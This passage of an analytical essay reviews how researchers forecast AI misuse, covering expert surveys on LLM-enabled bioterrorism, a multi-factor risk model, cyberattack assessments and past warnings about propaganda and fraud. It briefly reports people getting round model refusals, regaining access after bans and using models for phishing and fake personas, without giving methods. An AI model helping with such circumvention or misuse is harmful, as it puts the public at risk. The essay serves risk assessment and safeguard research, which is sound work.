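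The results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, give a rough idea of how much capability someone would lose if Anthropic closed their account. They would lose a lot on the steering task, where Kimi K3 hit the easiest target on only 15% of flights. A ban would have made much less difference in a second test, dropping a simulated payload on a stationary target, where Kimi K3 came within five metres on 83% of flights and Opus 5 did so on nearly all of them.

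## Expert forecasts and risk models

Anthropic's investigators could learn about drone work from real accounts, but no epidemic has been caused with a language model's help. Forecasts of such epidemics therefore depend on people's judgement, which researchers collect in surveys or use in a calculation.

### How judgement becomes a number

A researcher asks a question that will have a definite answer, such as whether a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and each participant gives a probability. Many researchers then ask again with a condition added ("suppose that by early 2026 a model can do X"). The difference between the two answers indicates how much the participant thinks X matters. Participants are usually a mix of specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

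The researcher then has to combine the answers. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. The median would stay at 0.3% even if the highest answer were 90%, which helps if that answer was careless but hides a serious risk if it was right. One study's median can therefore differ widely from another's mean even if the two groups hold similar views.

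### The 2025 forecasts of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

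Most participants did not expect that result until after 2030, but when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio checked, OpenAI's o3 had already achieved it. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably met another of the 13 conditions.

The arithmetic partly supports the conclusion that the experts' forecast was now 1.5%. A person who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capability can think the capability at most 20% likely to arrive in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once it arrives, a consistent forecaster moves to 1.5%.

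But forecasters who thought the virology result was years away may have assumed that models would by then have improved in every other area too, including some that matter more in a laboratory. An early result without those other improvements is a weaker sign of danger than the one they had in mind. FRI's next survey of biological risk, which began after o3's result, fits this explanation, since the median forecast for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because that survey had a different mix of participants, some of whom may not have known about o3.

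The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. If models enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though the experts had not tested them.

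### A test of the forecasters

Nearly everyone expects 2028 to pass without an epidemic, so the outcome will reveal little about who forecast it well. The Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without language models, offered a quicker check. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the share of novices in each group who would complete all three core tasks.

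| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Luck doesn't easily explain the errors in the right-hand column. Four of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), and a true success rate of up to about 13% could plausibly have produced that result. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above that range.

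The ranking of the groups is less certain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the difference was not quite statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists' median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, and the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The actual factor was about 0.8, so the virologists were closer on this measure. Their larger mistake was overestimating what novices could do with the internet alone, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

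FRI's participants made errors in opposite directions. They expected models to match virologists on a written test years later than the models did, and they overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Adjusting all such forecasts in the same direction would not correct both errors.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. They again estimated the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is much smaller than the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

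The forecasters who didn't change their estimates may have had good reason. The question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, and someone who worried mainly about accidents had little to learn from a trial with novices. Because the question included accidents, only part of the 0.3% is a forecast of misuse.

FRI also asked how the forecasters would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a large effect. If 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of people with models succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. These answers roughly fit a pattern in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to their success rate. Multiplying that 0.1 by five and by ten gives total risks of 0.7% and 1.2%. FRI did not ask the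 forecasters to split the risk this way, but such a split would explain why a fivefold uplift only about doubled their estimates.

The forecasters didn't expect to see that uplift soon. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of people with access to models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a trial of this size. By then, the forecasters had seen the same result and one another's answers, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

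### Righetti's risk model

FRI's forecasters could use any method to reach their 0.3% forecast. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) instead breaks the judgement into parts, estimates each one and multiplies them. He covers only one threat model, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger organisations and biological agents such as anthrax.

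His calculation compares the present with a future in which models cross two thresholds. A randomised trial would have to find that a model enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts would have to judge that models also help to produce "satisfactory" attack plans. The risk is a product of six factors, which he estimated from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey:

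| Factor | Baseline | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A: people of each type | 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates; 20 million science graduates; 200 million others | The same |
| L: share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| O: share whom the authorities or other defences would stop | Varies by type | The same |
| *People who could do it, from A, L and O* | *89,000* | *981,000* |
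| R: number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| E: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| *Chance of an epidemic per year* | *0.15%* | *1.05%* |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| *Expected deaths per year* | *2,000* | *14,000* |

The totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its likely range and multiplies the draws. Multiplying the rounded inputs therefore doesn't give exactly these totals.

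The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are science graduates and members of the public, whom Righetti thinks much less likely to try than the average specialist. He does assume that they become twice as likely to try once models can help. Treating every capable person as equally dangerous would overstate the increase in risk.

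Dividing the annual risk by E gives the implied number of attempts per year. Someone able to make the virus would try about once in 130 years at baseline, and about once in 19 years with the thresholds crossed. Many readers will find these frequencies easier to judge than annual risks of 0.15% and 1.05%.

E is one of the least certain factors, since nobody has a record of engineered epidemics to count. Righetti puts it between 10% and 40%. Changing it scales everything after it:

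| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Baseline risk per year | Risk with thresholds crossed | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08% | 0.53% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 0.15% | 1.05% | 12,000 |
| 40% | 0.30% | 2.10% | 24,000 |

Every row shows the same sevenfold increase, so E doesn't affect the relative increase in harm. But E matters a great deal to a developer whose limit is an absolute amount of harm. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. If E were 10%, the same conversion would give about $50 billion, which would not meet that definition.

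A change in L, by contrast, affects the increase but not the baseline. If the trial found that models enabled an additional 5% of graduates to make the virus instead of 10%, the increase would shrink. Researchers can measure L with a trial, so its estimate is the easiest to improve.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates of the risk were 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% with the thresholds crossed. The increase amounts to about 6,000 added deaths, which also comes to only about $50 billion by Righetti's conversion. Because they had read his report, their rough agreement with him is not independent support. All the estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with the thresholds crossed is 0.15% to 13% a year.

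### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a broader exercise. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The 272 experts took part in three rounds in late 2025, dividing their probability for each of 24 AI risks among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

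The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations took no new precautions. The highest estimate in that scenario was 21.5%, for models with dangerous capabilities. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to misuse, stayed above 10% even if organisations took practical precautions.

One way to check such numbers is to combine them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories overlap, because a weapon made with a model's help could count under several, so the implied total is probably lower, though it can't be below 21.5%.

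That result is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Its median expert saw at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, since Saeri and colleagues report means and FRI reports medians, and the Delphi experts could also count harm other than deaths and financial damage.

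Saeri and colleagues warn that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. They also suspect that the scale's levels aren't equivalent across kinds of harm, because permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The ranking, which places weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks, is probably more reliable than the percentages, as long as the scale doesn't favour one kind of harm.

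### Harms that nobody has imagined

Every method so far needs somebody to name the harm before anyone can estimate it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies only on past events assigns zero probability to everything in the other two groups.

Their remedy is to have one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams start again. Each round is meant to move some harms from unimagined to imagined. For the calculation, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula, in which N is the number of events in a period and each Z is the loss from one of them:

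total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected annual loss equals the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. A hypothetical attack with a 2% chance of happening each year and a cost of $50 billion would add $1 billion to the expected annual loss, but an analyst who waited for the first attack before counting it would add nothing.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government run an exercise for the most severe AI risks like the one it runs for terrorism insurance. American law requires insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spread radioactive material in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the hour and the wind.

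It makes sense to keep the teams apart because someone who has spent a month on a detailed scenario may forget that details make a story more convincing but less likely. An attack on a bank, for example, must be at least as probable as an attack on a bank on payday with Model M. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) had already criticised policymakers for replacing probabilistic thinking with fictional scenarios when predicting the effects of AI. The underwriters assign probabilities to the scenarios, and might also calm people by showing that a frightening one is very unlikely.

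The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers had to estimate what the bomb would cost them but not how likely it was. They can work out the cost from the buildings and workers they insure. But underwriters have no claims record from AI-enabled catastrophes, so their probabilities would be judgements much like those of FRI's experts. It is also impossible to tell from a growing list of scenarios how many are still missing.

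### Predictions that can fail

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center report *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people assume a failure has already happened and work out what would have caused it. They end the report with nine predictions, all of which they describe as falsifiable, about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI makes possible.

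Casper explained some of the thinking in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A "major" event is a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come partly from laws on advanced AI. Investigators can count casualties and losses, but deciding whether an attack was "AI-enabled" is harder. If the attackers used a chatbot only to translate a manifesto, one investigator might classify the attack that way and another might not.

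One of Casper's expectations is that the harm will come through biology, chemistry or computer systems, the areas that AI companies and government institutes worry about most. If he means terrorism in general, a bombing that a chatbot helped to plan would prove him wrong. But the attack in the report's title page summary is cyber, biological or chemical by definition, so a claim about that attack alone couldn't be wrong and wouldn't be a prediction.

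Casper also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack with a closed, well-protected model would refute this, but people would be inclined to call any model's safeguards poor once terrorists had got past them. The prediction needs a standard that someone applies before the attack. Here is a stricter version, with invented figures:

> If a major AI-enabled terrorist attack occurs before 2032, there is an 80% probability that an official inquiry will find the attackers relied on a model with public weights or on one whose safeguards independent testers had bypassed in under ten hours.

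Predictions about the first attack involving a language model can't be proven wrong unless such an attack occurs. A single attack would then settle many of them at once. Nine correct predictions about that attack would be impressive, but weaker evidence of skill than correct predictions about nine separate events.

Precise criteria can also exclude relevant events. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models were already public, though someone who had predicted that governments would soon step in might think it should have.

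Some forecasts about misuse can almost be checked every year. The same survey asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Both look cautious, because losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 and would reach about $87 billion in 2031 at the same growth rate. The published total will test these forecasts, but it won't show how much of the crime involved AI, and people will also have to agree on how fast AI progressed.

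### Guesses and visible assumptions

Most of these numbers could fairly be called guesses. Nobody has measured how many science graduates per million would try to start an epidemic, and multiplying that figure by five others makes the result look more scientific without making it more accurate. Righetti himself notes that two earlier studies of nuclear terrorism, by Bunn and by Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. He also cites advice that work on terrorism should be only "semi-quantitative", with the numbers alongside a written account of the threat.

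The usual defence of numerical estimates is that they make explicit the assumptions that verbal judgements leave unstated. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more conflict outside the great powers is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This conveys how confident the assessment is that harm would rise, but it is consistent with either a 1% rise or a tenfold one. Sceptics can be just as vague. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight, and it is hard to say how many attacks would prove that wrong. If Subrahmanian and Righetti both gave values for the six factors, they could at least see whether they disagree about what terrorists want, what they can do, or what happens after an attack.

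That reply is a convincing defence of writing the numbers down, but it doesn't make the total more believable. The total will also be slow to correct from experience, because ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.09 times as likely if the annual risk were 0.15% as if it were 1.05%. Researchers can learn faster by testing the factors separately, and Active Site has already run a trial of the kind that L needs. R and E can't be tested this way, and a reader's assumptions about them can differ from Righetti's by a factor of ten without anyone having grounds to object.

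A calculation can also leave out a connection between factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares scenario-based estimates with Bayesian networks, which map how factors depend on one another and use evidence about one to update the rest. If models made people both more able and more willing to attack, a network could represent that link explicitly. However, experts have to supply many more probabilities for a network, and they already find this difficult.

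Jackson and colleagues list open questions about risk modelling, based on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis. These include how to structure a risk model, how much of the range of possible harms to cover, how to combine test results with opinions, how to validate the output, and who should keep the model up to date. Nuclear engineers faced similar questions when they produced the first large study of reactor accidents in 1975, but they could list the ways a reactor's parts might fail. Nobody can list all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model. The European code for AI developers still requires "state of the art" risk modelling, although there is no agreement on what that is.

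For now, a wide range may be more useful than a single figure. Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% is enough for a government that would act on an annual risk of 0.1%, but not for one that would act only at 1%, because the risk could be above or below that threshold.

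## Warning signs on record and what followed them

People were warning about the misuse of AI years before ChatGPT. Some of those warnings are now old enough to compare with events, though nobody can yet check a forecast about an epidemic in 2028.

A warning can be right about a technology but wrong about how people will misuse it. For misuse that has occurred, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what people used the technology for, who they were, and how often they did it. The American fear in the 1980s was that Soviet spies would use published encryption code to break into networks. That fear was wrong about both the purpose and the users, because criminals misused the code to hide their activities.

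Goldstein and Sastry attribute errors in forecasting misuse partly to "mirroring", in which analysts assume that adversaries would act as the analysts themselves would. People who spend their careers thinking about espionage may overlook a criminal who only wants to avoid getting caught. Defences chosen for the wrong threat can then miss the real one, as stronger protection for government networks would not have stopped a criminal from encrypting a hard drive.

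### Propaganda and fraud

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected criminals to automate phishing messages tailored to each victim, and propagandists to produce fake videos and personalised disinformation on a large scale. Their evidence came mostly from research. Image generators were improving quickly, and in 2016 two security researchers had built software that wrote tweets tailored to individual Twitter users to get them to click on a link.

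A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several fluent paragraphs. It published only a small version because of a similar fear that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in May, August and November, and looked for misuse in the meantime. It found people discussing misuse on online forums, but no direct evidence that anyone had gone further. The delay may also have given OpenAI less control than it hoped, because in August two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

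No wave of machine-written propaganda followed the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI had good evidence that the model's text could pass as genuine. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But nobody had shown that propagandists were short of writers, and GPT-2's text often became incoherent, so a person still had to pick out the usable parts.

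A bigger test of the political warnings came in 2024, when dozens of countries held elections and much better models were cheap. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive, and the two researchers judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election, and no evidence that they affected the result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

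These studies are better evidence about faked pictures and voices than about text. Viewers may notice a fake video of a candidate, but a comment written by a language model looks like any other comment. Fake text was the danger OpenAI described in 2019. OpenAI's investigators found covert campaigns that used its models to write posts in 2024, though most reached few real people. So the warnings were right that propagandists would adopt the technology, but they seem to have overstated its effect on elections, at least up to 2024.

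The warnings about fraud have proved more accurate. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In an experiment with 101 people published that year, Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked on a link in phishing emails that a model had researched and written by itself, the same rate as for emails by human experts and well above the 12% for generic ones. By 2026 a single studio was using Claude to run thousands of invented personas on its dating apps. Large, well-documented frauds therefore appeared about six years after the 2018 warning. How much AI has added to total losses remains unknown, because the FBI's yearly cybercrime figures combine all methods.

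Fraudsters and propagandists probably lacked different things. A romance scam needs someone to talk to each victim for weeks, so a model that does the talking removes a large expense, and the scam may be profitable even if only one target in a thousand falls for it. Propagandists already had plenty of text, but they needed to reach and persuade many people. The 2018 researchers predicted the tools accurately, but predicting which misusers the tools would help most was much harder.

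### Cyberattacks

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. It published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The NCSC's terms have fixed meanings on a British government scale, where "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%. The evidence included classified intelligence, so outsiders can check the predictions but not all of the reasoning.

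On 22 June 2026, the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint statement that they expected advanced models to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes the statement as a rare step. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were by then finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not seen attackers exploit more of them.

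Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Horne's warning about the coming months therefore came roughly two months after the rise began. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since attackers can use AI without exploiting more flaws. But they suggest that even a national agency may need weeks to recognise a change.

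| NCSC forecast | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2024: AI almost certainly increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Hard to score without an agreed count of AI-assisted attacks in those years |
| January 2024: AI gives novices no help in moving through a network after a break-in | Possibly too low. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, 54 had used AI for this, but their owners may not have been novices |
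| May 2025: most groups use or adapt commercial and open models | Correct. Attackers combined ready-made tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access |
| May 2025: attackers exploit more known flaws that owners have not fixed | Apparently correct, since the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in the autumn attacks |
| May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Undecided. The FBI describes "largely automated" attacks, but "advanced" has no agreed meaning |

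The NCSC's forecast that a fully automated attack was unlikely before 2027 is the hardest to judge. In the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Models have since completed whole attacks by themselves in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, but this does not show that criminals have used that ability. Even a clear case before 2027 would not discredit the forecast, because "unlikely" does not mean impossible.

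The NCSC seems to have misjudged the timing more than the kind of attack. In a 2026 speech reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said he expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. Something close to that may already have begun in September 2026. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC had also expected advanced uses to remain limited to well-resourced groups in the near term, but said this could change as better models spread.

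The January 2024 analysts proposed treating more frequent, complex and damaging attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. This test is too easy to pass. Attacks can also increase because of a war, a new criminal business or a flaw in popular software, and each increase would count as confirmation.

### How much of the autumn rise was due to AI

Some sources link the autumn attacks to AI more firmly than others, but the only total comes from a source that doesn't identify AI as the cause.

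| Evidence | What it measures | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, since September | "A marked rise", with no published count | Firm for the attacks it describes, because it identifies the tools |
| Japan's privacy regulator, 1–16 October | 830 reports of unauthorised access | None in the count itself, which covers every method |
| FBI, since at least October | Campaigns in several sectors, with no victims named | Firm for the campaigns it describes, which it bases on reports and investigations |

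Japan has the clearest numbers. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), companies reported 303 incidents in September and then 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose from about 10 to 52. At September's rate there would have been about 160 reports in those 16 days, which leaves roughly 670 unexplained. But reports had been rising before October, averaging about 190 a month from April to August, compared with 105 a month in the previous financial year.

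Xinhua does not mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but "many" could mean a fifth of them or four fifths. The number of reported breaches may also rise faster than the number of break-ins. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to attacks through contractors. If hackers break into one contractor that serves 50 companies, all 50 may have to report a breach.

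In Britain and the United States, investigators have better reasons to blame AI for particular attacks. The NCSC and the FBI both describe the use of Artex, an AI tool for testing a network's security. The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), explains that such tools act unusually fast and may leave their name in a victim's records. (A presidential order directs US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Attackers could hide these traces and go uncounted, or fake them.

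Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that American officials attributed most of the widespread computer outages that autumn to technical faults. The US cybersecurity agency did report "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, but the FBI announced no arrests and identified no culprits.

AI-assisted attacks can also increase without AI causing more attacks overall. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month, and the share in which attackers use AI rises from 10% to 60%. AI-assisted attacks have increased sixfold, but the total is the same. To estimate how many attacks AI added, someone would need the total and the AI share for the same country before and after September.

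There are still good reasons to think AI contributed. The NCSC found that the new tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which should lead to more of them. The main uncertainty is the size of the effect. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports the NCSC's view that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Warnings of more attacks on neglected systems therefore look well founded so far, but the NCSC saw little to support warnings of entirely new kinds of attack.

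### Mass-casualty terrorism

Warnings about biological weapons became prominent in 2023, partly because of the MIT classroom exercise. Since then, models have outscored virologists on a written test, and scientists linked to hostile states have evaded Anthropic's controls, though their intentions are unknown. More than three years later, no known mass-casualty biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack has involved help from a language model. That is strong evidence against any claim that chatbots would soon lead to a catastrophe, but very weak evidence about a risk of 1% a year, because at that rate three years would usually pass without one.

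Models have played a part in ordinary violence, however. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article from September 2026, cites the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, which police called the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools and trained supporters to use them. Subrahmanian adds that Indian investigators accused a suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi of using YouTube and ChatGPT for information. None of these cases shows what the attackers could have done without a model.

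Some terrorism researchers think that people who warn of AI-enabled catastrophes misunderstand how terrorists choose their tools. A terrorist needs something that works, is easy to get and has the desired effect on an audience. Guns, knives and vehicles meet these conditions at little cost. AI can speed up propaganda, translation and research on targets, but terrorists could mostly do these things already. Unusual weapons still require skill and equipment. Al-Qaeda put considerable effort into chemical and biological weapons around 2000 but never developed a serious operational capability. Machine-written propaganda may even repel followers who want religious authority or personal commitment.

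The sceptics also point to past warnings, such as President Obama's in 2009 that terrorists could use a few keystrokes as "a weapon of mass disruption". Investigators still cannot confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. In the years after the warning, terrorists killed people with vehicles and knives and broadcast their attacks on social media, so the researchers who had paid attention to livestreaming made the more useful prediction.

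Subrahmanian agrees with much of this, and notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose the group to the police. But this reasoning applies best to groups with supporters and political goals. Cults and individuals who simply want mass death have less to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and sought biological weapons decades before language models existed. Subrahmanian therefore thinks even a small probability of catastrophe justifies continued vigilance.

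If terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools, as the sceptics argue, they should also adopt chatbots for ordinary attacks if these prove reliable enough, since chatbots are cheap and easy to use. Breaking Defense considers this the most likely danger and compares the 2015 attacks in San Bernardino, which killed 14 people, and Paris, which killed 130. It attributes much of the difference in deaths to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI could improve. The comparison probably overstates what a chatbot could add, since the Paris attackers also had a large team, combat experience and an organisation behind them.

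The disagreement about weapons of mass destruction depends largely on why terrorists have rarely used them. If most groups don't want such weapons, better models will change little. If some groups wanted them but lacked the skill, their past behavior is a poor guide to what they would do with expert help. At least one group, Aum Shinrikyo, did want them. It had trained scientists and still fell far short of its aims, so expert knowledge alone may not be enough.

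### Six kinds of warning sign

The signs in these histories concern different steps between intent and harm, and each can appear when no serious misuse follows.

| Sign | Example | What it indicates | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising capability | GPT-2 writes articles that people find credible | A misuser might gain more from the model | The model improves at something misusers didn't lack |
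| Weak safeguards | The MIT students get around refusals with methods they found online | More people could get harmful help | The help has little value, or is easy to find elsewhere |
| Actors' interest | The Islamic State circulates a guide to AI tools | Some people intend to use AI for harm | They talk about it, or use it only for minor tasks |
| Repeated attempts | Someone regains access to Claude days after a ban | The user is persistent and has other options | Monitoring improves, or the user has an innocent reason to evade controls |
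| Falling cost | New tools let attackers search many systems cheaply | Attacks on less valuable targets become worthwhile | The model was only a small part of the total cost |
| Spread to open-weight models | Attackers in autumn 2026 use cheap open models | Bans and withdrawals will have less effect | Nearly everyone who downloads the models is harmless |

Rising capability and weak safeguards correspond to Goldstein and Sastry's plausibility and performance stages, and testers can look for both before release. Interest and repeated attempts are evidence of observed use. They are usually better predictors of misuse, but they tend to appear later, when there is less time to respond.

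Falling cost and the spread to open-weight models are easy to measure badly. Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing website Hugging Face in May 2026. That count is weak evidence about misuse, because one capable model could matter more than 100,000 weak ones. A better measure would be how long an open model takes to match a closed one on the task that worries the forecaster.

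Signs are more informative in combination when they concern different steps. In 2019 GPT-2 showed rising capability, and within months anyone could download it, but the only sign of interest was some talk on forums. Before the rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026, a forecaster could have seen all six signs. For biological weapons, capability has risen and safeguards have sometimes failed, but there is still little evidence of determined attackers. These cases are consistent with interest and repeated attempts being the signs to watch, but three cases are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio for any sign.

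### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning can look false because people acted on it. In a hypothetical example, analysts issue 20 warnings, each about an attack with a 50% chance of happening if nobody responds. Companies ignore ten of them and respond to the other ten, which cuts the chance of those attacks to 10%. On average, five of the ignored warnings come true, and so does one of the warnings that companies responded to. Someone who counts six correct warnings out of 20 will conclude that the analysts exaggerate, even though their original probabilities were right.

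People whose warnings were wrong can also claim that precautions prevented the harm, so that claim needs its own evidence. GPT-2 provides some, because OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 after delaying it. If the delay had been preventing a surge of propaganda, the surge should have come soon after the release. It did not, which suggests that the immediate danger had been small, although the delay may have given other researchers time to prepare.

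The autumn cyberattacks could provide a better test. The NCSC judged that standard precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it had seen. If attackers mostly broke into organisations that had ignored advice to take these precautions, and failed against similar ones that had followed it, the warnings were accurate and prevented harm. Investigators would have to choose the organisations carefully, because those that follow advice may also have bigger budgets and better staff.

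No such comparison exists for biological weapons. Several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025, and no attack followed, but none had occurred before either. Blocked attempts with a clear harmful purpose would be some evidence that the safeguards had helped. Without a record of such attempts, we can't tell whether the safeguards stopped someone or nobody tried.

### Forgotten failures

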